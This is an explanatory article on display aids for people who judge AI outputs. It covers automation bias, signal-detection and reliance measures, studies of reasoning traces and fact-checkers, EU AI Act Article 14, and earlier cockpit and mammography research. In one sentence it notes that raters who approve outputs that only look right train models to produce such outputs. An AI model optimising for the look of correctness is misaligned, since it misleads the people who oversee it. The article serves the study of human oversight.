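# Visualization Tools That Help People Judge AI Outputs

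## What are these aids, and what would it mean for one to work?

An *aid* is anything shown beside an AI model's output to help a person judge it, such as words shaded by probability, a confidence bar, a list of sources or a second model's opinion. People who check AI outputs increasingly have such aids. The person who judges whether the output is correct, safe or authentic is the *overseer*, or the *rater* when someone pays for the judgments as labels. Research on aids grew out of human-computer interaction and older work on automation in cockpits and hospitals. More recently it has become part of *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that would let people supervise models whose work they could not reliably check unaided. It is still an open question whether aids make overseers better at telling good outputs from bad ones or mainly make them agree with a machine.

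A rater has to decide whether one sentence from a chatbot is true: "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, in physics, in 1911." It is false, because the 1911 prize was for chemistry. The sentence reads as smoothly as a true one, so a rater who sees only the sentence must remember the correct field or look it up. If the screen shades the words with the lowest probability, and the shading falls on "1911", the rater looks up the year, finds it correct and may well click "accurate". If the screen instead shows a second model's wrong verdict, "Accurate", beside the text, the rater can finish in two seconds.

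In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to judge 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Some worked alone, while others could see parts of an AI fact-checker's work.

### What the aids show

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, sorts aids into four groups: a model's predictions, information about a single prediction (such as its uncertainty or an explanation), information about the model as a whole, and features of the workflow, such as making people answer before they see the machine's answer. In most of those experiments, the model predicted a label or a number, such as a diagnosis or a house price, and the prediction itself was the aid. When people judge a chatbot's sentence, the aid is separate from the sentence and often comes from another model, so it makes more sense to sort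 aids by what they put on the screen. The table runs roughly from the aids that suggest an answer least to those that suggest it most.

| What the aid shows | On the Curie sentence | How strongly it suggests an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the output | Every word tinted by its probability | Weakly; the tint describes the text and carries no claim about truth |
| A summary of many outputs | A chart of the chatbot's error rate by topic | Weakly for any one sentence |
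| Outside evidence | Search results and a quotation from a biography | Moderately; the rater still has to compare |
| The model's uncertainty | "1911" shaded as doubtful | Moderately; the unshaded words look safe |
| An explanation | Steps of reasoning that end in "physics" | Strongly; it argues for one answer |
| A critique or verdict | "The 1911 prize was for chemistry", or just "Accurate" | Most strongly; it is an answer |

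The order is approximate, and design can change it. The effect of a confidence score depends on what it is attached to. Beside a verdict, "95%" makes the verdict harder to ignore. Jain and colleagues therefore call an aid "less leading" when it contains only search results and quotations, and "more leading" when it adds the checker's labels and confidence. They also count a small debate as less leading, even though it contains two full verdicts, because one argues for "accurate" and the other for "inaccurate".

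Several of these aids use the probabilities that a language model computes. The model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and a selection rule picks one. After the words "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in", a model might assign 0.60 to "chemistry", 0.35 to "1911" and 0.01 to "physics" (the figures are invented). Ranked by probability, "chemistry" is first and "1911" second, and a display can color words by probability or by rank. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can also run finished text through it, including text that a person wrote, to see how predictable each word was.

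A token probability measures how likely a word was to come next, which is related to whether the claim is true but is not the same thing. In the example, "1911" is correct but gets only 0.35, because the sentence could equally well have gone on to name the field. A model that has picked up a common mistake will give the wrong word a high probability. Researchers often use other methods to measure confidence in a whole judgment. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded the badly formatted results, and used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the most common rating as its confidence.

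### Ways to succeed and ways to fail

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's cues instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of mistake. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because no cue flagged it, and an *error of commission* is acting on a wrong cue. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions, participants made both, overlooking hazards that triggered no alert and acting on false alerts. The rater who checks only the shaded "1911" and passes over "physics" makes an error of omission, while the rater who clicks "accurate" because the second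 model's label reads "Accurate" makes an error of commission.

*Overreliance* means accepting a machine's output or advice when it is wrong, as that second rater does. *Underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right, as when the rater dismisses the second model's correct objection that the prize was for chemistry. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that both words describe behavior, not feelings. A rater may distrust the checker and still follow it to save time. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting what is right and rejecting what is wrong, case by case. For example, the rater accepts the chemistry objection and rejects a bad one a sentence later.

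A rater who misjudges a sentence after seeing a wrong verdict from the checker might have misjudged it anyway. Jain and colleagues therefore measure overreliance by testing whether raters with the aid made more mistakes than raters without it on the sentences the checker got wrong. For underreliance, they simply count the mistakes that raters with the aid still made when the checker was right.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. If a calibrated checker marks a hundred verdicts "70%", about seventy of them should be correct. An overseer can still misread perfectly calibrated numbers.

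The most demanding standard in common use is *complementary performance*, which requires a person and a machine together to do better than either alone. In the first round of the Gemini study, individual raters without help were right 75.1% of the time, and the AI checker was right 87.7% of the time. An aid that raised those raters' accuracy to 85% would be a large improvement for them, but it would not meet this standard because the checker alone would still be more accurate.

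"The aid works" can mean several things. At the least, overseers should judge more accurately with it than without it. If the purpose is to catch a machine's mistakes, they should also do no worse when the aid is wrong or gives no signal, since those are the cases people want a human for. A change in behavior is not enough. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer difficult medical questions with a language model's help, and varied how finely the display broke down the model's uncertainty. The displays changed how much people relied on the model and how they checked it, but did not reliably improve accuracy, possibly because the questions were so hard.

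### Two expectations

The argument for aids is that much useful information doesn't appear in an AI's output, and that showing it would help people spend their limited time where it matters most. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models deliver fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, so readers can't detect it from the prose. Readers also can't see the probabilities behind the words or the pages that a checking model has already searched. The theory behind uncertainty displays, given in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, is that showing people when a model is unsure should prompt them to fall back on their own judgment or other sources, provided the estimates are reliable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, is more hopeful, holding that any well-designed method of assistance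 should let the team outperform both the human and the AI. But it also warns that raters who rely on the assistant badly could cancel the benefit of having a human involved.

The opposing expectation is that the aid replaces the checking it was meant to support. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes the argument of Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to work through all the information they have. Checking takes effort and following a cue takes almost none, so even a diligent rater with a queue of sentences has a decent reason to go along with a checker that is usually right. But the rater then contributes nothing when the checker is wrong.

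Both expectations can hold for the same aid. Suppose it is right on a share *a* of cases, raises the overseer's accuracy by *g* on those, and lowers it by *l* on the rest. The net change is *a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *l*. If *g* is 10 percentage points and *l* is 30, an aid that is right 90% of the time raises overall accuracy by 6 points. On harder material, where it is right 60% of the time, the same aid lowers accuracy by 6 points, even though the display and the people are the same. Believers in aids are in effect counting on good design to bring *l* close to zero, while skeptics think that people following the cue makes both *g* and *l* large.

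### Why the answer matters

Developers use human ratings to train and test AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, they adjust a model toward the outputs that people rated highly. Jain and colleagues note that if raters approve of outputs that only look right, training rewards the model for producing them. Using AI raters instead would not remove the problem, because people would still supply judgments to train and test those raters.

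Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a common version of this work, where people correct labels proposed by a machine. Errors they miss end up in the data used to train later models. The 2,784 participants each judged statements about ten tables from company reports, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The researchers wrote the statements by hand to control the mistakes. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the accounting rules.

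This experiment is the main example that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses in assessing automation bias. The report, an official review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that evidence for it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The bias appears to vary in size and persistence with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The report cites Beck's experiment as finding that people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and when they had favorable attitudes toward AI.

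The first finding is weaker than it sounds. When participants had to supply the right figure for every suggestion they rejected, they accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical model. The extra work seems to have made people more willing to say "correct" without making them worse at telling correct from incorrect. The finding on attitudes is a correlation, and it rests on the 1,230 participants who had answered an earlier survey. The experiment also cannot show how many of the mistakes people would have made without suggestions, because every participant saw them.

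Bengio and colleagues mention several remedies: helping users form accurate expectations of a system, making them think slowly and deliberately, and running "reliance drills", in which an organization tests whether its staff rely too heavily on AI. They also say that early encounters with a system strongly shape later behavior. Beck and colleagues tested for this effect by making the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and found no meaningful difference in participants' behavior on the next seven. There is little long-term evidence, and little data on how people use these systems outside experiments.

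Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply "high-risk" systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware of this tendency and to "correctly interpret" the output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output. The article sets no test of whether an interpretation tool makes anyone's judgment more accurate. It covers systems in use, so it does not apply to a rater who labels chatbot sentences for a training set.

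Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms these dates. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

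## How can an experiment tell better judgment from more agreement?

The law provides no test, so researchers have had to devise their own. An aid that only makes people agree with the AI more often can pass the most obvious test, which is to give the aid to some overseers but not others and compare how accurately the two groups judge outputs.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. An aid that persuades people to accept everything will bring them to 90% accuracy, although they now catch none of the model's mistakes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how large such an empty gain can be. They consider a person who makes yes-or-no decisions with a model's advice and has no ability to tell good advice from bad. If the model is right on a share *p* of cases and the person accepts a share *A* of its answers,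 the person's expected accuracy is

*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*)

When the AI is right 90% of the time (*p* = 0.9), someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones and accepts 70% of them can expect to be right 66% of the time. If that person accepts every answer, their accuracy rises 24 points to 90%, even though their judgment hasn't improved.

Two aids can also produce the same accuracy while having opposite effects on how often people accept a model's answers. In a hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, the model is right 70% of the time, and people start by accepting half its answers at random, so half their decisions are correct. With one aid, they accept only 30% of the answers, all of them correct, which raises their accuracy to 60%. They reject every mistake, but also many correct answers. The other aid also raises accuracy to 60%, but people now accept 90% of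 the answers, including every mistake, and the few they reject are all correct. Anyone who wants people to catch errors would choose the first aid and avoid the second, but accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them.

### What a study has to compare

A study should randomly assign people to judge the same outputs with or without the aid. It should also measure how accurate the aid is on its own. For a fact-checker that gives verdicts, this is the accuracy of those verdicts. The checker in the Gemini study was more accurate than the unaided raters, so raters who only copied it would have appeared to judge much better. If an aid gives no verdicts, researchers first need a rule for turning its output into verdicts, such as "reject any sentence with a word below 2% probability", and can then score that rule. If people who see the shading do no better than the rule, they add nothing to it.

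The *deference baseline* is the accuracy a person would reach by accepting every answer the machine gives. When people judge a model's answers directly, the baseline is the share of those answers that are right. When they also see a checker's verdicts, deferring means copying those verdicts, so the baseline is the checker's own accuracy.

An overseer must reject more wrong answers than right ones to beat the baseline of accepting every answer, which is hard when the model is usually right. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right. An overseer who rejects 7 of the 10 wrong answers and 18 of the 90 right ones can tell them apart fairly well, but judges only 79% of the answers correctly, compared with 90% for someone who accepts them all without reading them.

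People who design job tests have run into the same problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) discusses exams in which candidates may use an AI assistant, and defines the "AI floor" as the success rate from submitting the AI's output unchanged. A question with a high floor is nearly useless for measuring the person. If the floor is *c* and a candidate's chance of success is *P*, the statistical information in the question is multiplied by 1 − *c*/*P*. With a floor of 0.90 and a candidate who succeeds 95% of the time, about 5% of the information is left. The paper recommends setting the floor by the strongest low-effort strategy, not the plainest, and measuring it again whenever the model changes. Both recommendations also apply to studies of aids.

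Some experimenters choose cases so that half the machine's answers are wrong. This sets the deference baseline, the score someone would get by always agreeing with the machine, at 50% and gives people plenty of mistakes to catch or miss. It also makes the experiment less realistic, since few people would keep using a model that failed half the time, and overseers may behave differently when errors are rare. Whatever the mix, experimenters have to report results separately for cases where the machine was right and cases where it was wrong.

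### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, measures a person's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones separately from their readiness to accept answers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who watch for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Let *H* be the share of correct answers that an overseer accepts, and *F* the share of incorrect answers that the overseer accepts.

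The theory supposes that every answer gives the overseer some impression of how correct it is. Right answers make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so the two kinds form overlapping bell curves. The overseer says "correct" to anything above a personal threshold. *Discrimination*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

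d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. An overseer who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero. A negative *c* means the overseer leans towards saying "correct", and a positive *c* means they lean towards saying "incorrect".

The decent detective above accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.37 and a *c* of −0.16. Suppose an aid raises those rates to 90% and 47%. Discrimination (d′) stays almost the same at 1.36, while *c* drops to −0.60. With the model that is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises from 79% to about 86%. With an even mix of right and wrong answers, it falls from 75% to about 71%. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could therefore call the aid a success or a failure,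 depending on the mix of right and wrong answers in the study.

An aid that only shifts a person's criterion can still be useful, because someone who is too suspicious of a good model should accept more of its outputs. But the aid hasn't helped them find the mistakes, and a line of text stating the model's accuracy might have the same effect.

The formulas assume bell curves of equal width. They can't be calculated when someone accepts every answer, because z(1) is infinite, so researchers adjust the counts slightly in that case. Pooling answers from people with different thresholds also tends to underestimate a typical individual's d′.

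### Counting changes of mind

*H* and *F* record what people accepted, but not whether the machine influenced them. As Ibrahim and colleagues explain, some studies therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice, then count how often people switch to it (the "switch fraction"). For numerical answers, researchers use the "weight of advice", which is how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice. Someone who first estimates 100, is advised 150 and settles on 130 has moved 60% of the way. Both measures show how much people follow advice, but not whether they were right to follow it.

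Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, keep the two-step procedure and add the correct answer. They leave out every case where the person and the machine agreed from the start, and define a pair of measures on the rest:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
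- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person stayed with the right answer.

A perfect overseer accepts all correct advice and rejects all wrong advice, scoring 100% on both measures. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, so if people merely agree more often, the first score should rise and the second should fall.

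Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people sort 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake, first alone and then with a classifier's advice. They chose the reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half. One group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the classifier. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within chance. The researchers conclude that the highlights did more than make people accept more advice, since that alone would have significantly lowered self-reliance.

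That conclusion is a little strong. Each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points, so the study could easily have missed a real drop in self-reliance. Participants without highlights mostly stuck to their first answer, whatever the advice. They switched to the machine's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, so the 71.9% is not good evidence for Schemmer and colleagues' view that they could recognize bad advice. With highlights, the two switching rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, which hints at some ability to tell good advice from bad but doesn't establish it.

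The paired measures have also revealed a trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, meaning people took more good advice. But they also produced lower relative self-reliance than no explanation, meaning people took more bad advice.

A combined score can hide the difference between better judgment and more agreement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice that draws on several kinds of data, found that explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against reading the gain as a better ability to tell right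 advice from wrong.

In the two-step procedure, people may cling to the answer they gave before seeing the machine's. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that many real decisions involve no independent human answer beforehand. The procedure is still the most common one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty used the two-step procedure and four showed the advice from the start (some used both).

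### A worked example: five ways to present a science answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could not easily check an AI's answers. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a notoriously hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each accurate judgment.

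The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the model's *reasoning trace*, the text it generates on the way to an answer, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth group saw arguments for the answer that another model had written afterwards, and the fifth saw such arguments both for and against it.

The paper's main claim is that only the two-sided arguments genuinely improved people's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers. It doesn't report d′, but its pooled results contain enough to work it out. They give recall, which is *H*, and precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because right and wrong answers were equally common, precision equals *H* / (*H* + *F*), and therefore

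*F* = recall × (1/precision − 1)

For reasoning traces, recall was 76.0% and precision 57.9%, so *F* is 0.760 × (1/0.579 − 1), or 55.3%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (*H*) | Wrong answers accepted (*F*) | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.4% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.0% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.5% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
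| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.3% | 0.57 | −0.42 |

People discriminated almost equally well with traces and two-sided arguments, but their criterion differed. Those who read a trace were more inclined to say "correct", while those who read both sides were about as inclined to say it as those who saw only the answer. The paper also lists *H* and *F* directly, with slightly different figures that lead to the same result (a d′ of 0.57 for traces, 0.54 for two-sided arguments and 0.16 for the answer alone).

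The paper is right that traces made people more accepting, but its data don't support the "only". It also states that only two-sided arguments brought "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, below the level for the answer alone. That level was 47.3%, but false trust was lower with all four kinds of explanation, at between 40.9% and 43.9%.

The statistical tests in the paper's appendix are consistent with the d′ calculation. They compare each condition with the two-sided arguments, allowing for differences between people and between problems. The odds of an accurate judgment were almost the same with traces as with two-sided arguments (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.933). They were lower with the answer alone (0.72, p = 0.032), though the 95% interval for the plain difference in accuracy, 7.3 points, runs from −2.6 to 17.0. Palod and colleagues don't test traces directly against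 the answer alone. Their clearest result is that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument as with both sides (p = 0.017).

With so few people, none of the differences in d′ is reliable. Each condition yielded about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Even if every judgment were independent, the 95% margin would be roughly ±0.36 on each d′ and ±0.5 on the difference between any two. The difference of 0.38 between traces and the bare answer falls inside that margin. The difference in criterion between traces and two-sided arguments, 0.23, also falls inside its margin of about ±0.26.

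The choice of cases matters here too. Suppose people accepted right and wrong answers at these same rates, but from a model that was right 90% of the time. Their accuracy would be 73% with traces, 66% with two-sided arguments and 59% with the answer alone. Traces would look clearly best, but only because accepting more answers raises accuracy when most answers are right. All three groups would do worse than someone who accepted every answer, who would be 90% accurate.

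The results also apply mainly to overseers who can't check an answer themselves. Participants judged the bare answer accurately 80.0% of the time on problems where they said they knew the answer at once, but only 46.7% of the time on problems they said they could not solve.

### How much could a perfect user gain?

An aid may fail because people use it badly or because it had little to offer them, and d′ can't distinguish between these explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing people with an imaginary perfect user. It builds on an earlier benchmark by Wu and colleagues for charts and other information displays, in which a researcher calculates how well a perfectly rational person would decide with and without the display. The difference is the most that anyone could gain from looking at it.

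Applied to advice, the calculation has four quantities, all in units of payoff, such as accuracy or money:

- The *rational baseline* is the better of two blanket policies, always following the person's own first answer or always following the machine.
- The *rational benchmark* is the score of a perfect user who, case by case, picks whichever of the two answers is more likely to be right, given everything on the screen.
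- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the score of a perfect user who must side with the machine exactly as often as the real participants did when the two disagreed, but can choose the best cases in which to do it.
- The *behavioral performance* is what the participants actually scored.

In an invented example, people alone score 75%, the machine alone 85%, the perfect user 93%, the constrained perfect user 92% and real people with advice 87%. Collaboration could add at most 8 points to the machine's score (93 − 85), and people gained 2 of them (87 − 85). Of the 6 they missed, 1 point (93 − 92) is *reliance loss*, which comes from following the machine too often or too seldom. The other 5 (92 − 87) are *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

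Separating these losses can change the explanation for why an aid failed. Bansal and colleagues found that explaining a model's answers to law-school admission questions brought no improvement, and suspected that the explanations made people rely on the model too much. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and agreed that people over-relied, but found that this did very little harm. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when the model is right and when it is wrong. If they are right, telling those participants to trust the model less would have helped very little, and a better aid would have shown them where the model tends to fail.

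Another reanalysis covered an experiment by Lai and Tan on deceptive hotel reviews. The perfect user scored barely higher than the model alone, because the model was so much better than the people that their first answers added almost nothing. No display could have produced much complementary performance in that experiment, so a null result would have been no evidence against the aid.

However, the benchmark overstates how well a perfect user could do. When every case is a different text, no case repeats often enough to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, which in effect lets the perfect user know which answer was correct. This exaggerates both the possible gain and the discrimination loss. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which understates both,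 and report the same conclusions.

Real people might gain a good deal from an explanation that only restates what the case and the model's answer already imply, but a perfect user would also gain nothing from it. The benchmark therefore measures how much room there is for improvement, and is little help in predicting which explanation a tired rater would find easiest to use.

### Why not just ask people?

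Many studies ask participants how much they trust a system or whether an explanation helped. These questions are easy to ask and show whether people would be willing to use a tool, but the answers are a poor measure of performance. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the highlights raised relative AI reliance by 9 points while average trust barely changed, from 4.45 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on a system accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. How often people follow advice also doesn't show whether they were right to follow it.

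Ratings of helpfulness have the same weakness. Palod and colleagues' participants rated one-sided arguments the most helpful format and traces the least, although traces scored slightly higher than the other formats on discrimination. Participants also accepted more answers when they found the trace helpful. They judged 86.7% of those answers correct and were accurate 55.8% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they judged only 35.6% of the answers correct and were accurate 66.7% of the time, because most of those answers were wrong.

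## What did earlier research on alarms, cockpit displays and medical aids find?

An early study of airline pilots showed that what people say about checking an alert can differ greatly from what they do. In the simulator study, which Aviation Today (2000) described, pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While they prepared, the researchers reminded them that an engine fire has five indicators besides a message on the crew alert display. The display then falsely reported a fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

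Part of the mismatch may come from memory. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in scenarios of this kind and found that they were likely to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not appeared. An overseer can therefore sincerely report checking something that was never on the screen.

### Missed events and false prompts

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who did flight tasks with a computer's help to people who did the same tasks without it. According to Aviation Today, no one had directly made this comparison before. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. Half had only the gauges, and the other half also had a computer that monitored the gauges and prompted them to act. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were always right, and told those with the computer that it was very reliable but not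 infallible.

Sometimes the computer gave no prompt when the gauges showed that the students needed to act. Students with the computer missed 41% of these events, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. At other times the computer gave a false prompt that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it about 65% of the time. The first result is stronger evidence because the 65% has no comparison group, since students without the computer had no prompts to follow.

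People using the computer lost 38 percentage points of accuracy on unprompted events. People without it were already right 97% of the time, so if the other events were just as easy to read off the gauges, the computer could have added at most 3 points there. It would then have had to prompt correctly on about 93% of all events to break even.

Skitka and her colleagues gave several explanations. People prefer whatever takes the least mental effort. They also work less hard and feel less responsible when they share a task, and they tend to obey authority. They may treat a computer as a teammate or as an authority. Aviation Today suggested that a pilot who has not been following events closely may also doubt his own understanding of them before he doubts the machine.

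If a weak sense of responsibility were the main cause of automation bias, holding people accountable should reduce it. Bengio and colleagues list accountability among the factors that automation bias varies with, but the evidence from pilots is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that may only be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to work carefully.

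In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because attention is central to both. They define complacency as monitoring an automated system less closely than it needs, and they found that it arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Someone who expects the machine to report any problem attends to other things and so misses problems it does not report. Inattention can also lead people to follow a false prompt, since they may look straight at a contradictory reading without taking it in.

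Their review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. It concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The warning that Skitka's students received did not protect them either.

### What a highlight hides

Highlights are designed to direct attention, so they raise the same concern even when they point at the right thing. In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) had 16 military personnel pilot a simulated drone and search the terrain for camouflaged targets. The display marked some of the targets, and the marks were correct either 100% or 75% of the time.

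Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, reported that in this line of research the marks helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. The size of this effect, called "attentional tunneling", depended on how reliable the marks were. Later work with headsets found the same trade-off, which Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) sum up in their title, *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*.

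This is a concern for tools that highlight doubtful words in a chatbot's answer. More accurate highlights would still leave unmarked a wrong word to which the model assigns a high probability. They could also make that word easier to miss, if people learn to read only the marked places.

### Displays that helped

Some displays did improve people's decisions, and the best-known example involves aircraft icing. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. They argued that pilots usually know only such a system's overall reliability, which doesn't tell them whether to follow it in a particular case.

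One group of pilots in the experiment knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other group also saw the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time. The pilots with the changing display stalled less often, and they were more likely to reverse what they had done when the aid's advice was wrong. The second result matters because a display that merely persuaded pilots to agree with the aid would have made those reversals less likely. The pilots could also feel whether the advice was working from how the aircraft responded, which is evidence that someone judging a sentence about Marie Curie doesn't have.

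It also matters whether an aid describes a problem or tells people what to do. In an earlier icing simulation, 27 pilots flew 20 approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a "status" display that described the problem, and nine had a "command" display that told them how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display. A pilot who sees a diagnosis still has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that the diagnosis does not fit.

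A related problem is that a plain alarm reduces an uncertain estimate to a yes or no. Suppose danger is present in 1 of every 100 checks, and the alarm sounds for 95% of dangers and 5% of safe cases. In 10,000 checks there will be 95 genuine alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 16% of the alarms are genuine. Responding slowly to such an alarm is fairly sensible, but it also delays the response to the 95 real dangers.

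A graded alarm indicates how likely a danger is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants had to keep a moving target on course while watching four numbers for signs of a problem. An automated monitor warned them how likely a problem was, using colors or synthetic speech. The graded warnings could improve how people divided their attention between the tasks, and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

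Even with grading, a designer must still decide how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid misses. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026), an experiment in which 68 people monitored drones for collisions, starts from earlier findings that false alarms and misses affect behavior differently. According to the paper, it is still unclear whether this is because one kind of error is more noticeable or because the two affect trust differently.

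### Mammography with and without computer marks

Radiologists widely adopted highlighting long before language models. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether each one needs follow-up. US regulators approved it in 1998, and the government's Medicare program began paying extra for its use in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare screening mammograms, at a nationwide cost of over $400 million a year.

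*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a test in which 20 film readers judged 60 cases with the software's output. Half of the cases contained cancer. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, so that the software's output was wrong for half of the cancers. Another 19 readers then judged the same cases without the output. Readers who had the output detected significantly fewer cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly.

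This looks similar to the 41% of missed events in Skitka's simulator, but among professional mammogram readers. The evidence is weaker, though, because the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and they ran the second group later to help explain the first group's results. Software in ordinary use would also miss a much smaller share of cancers than in this study.

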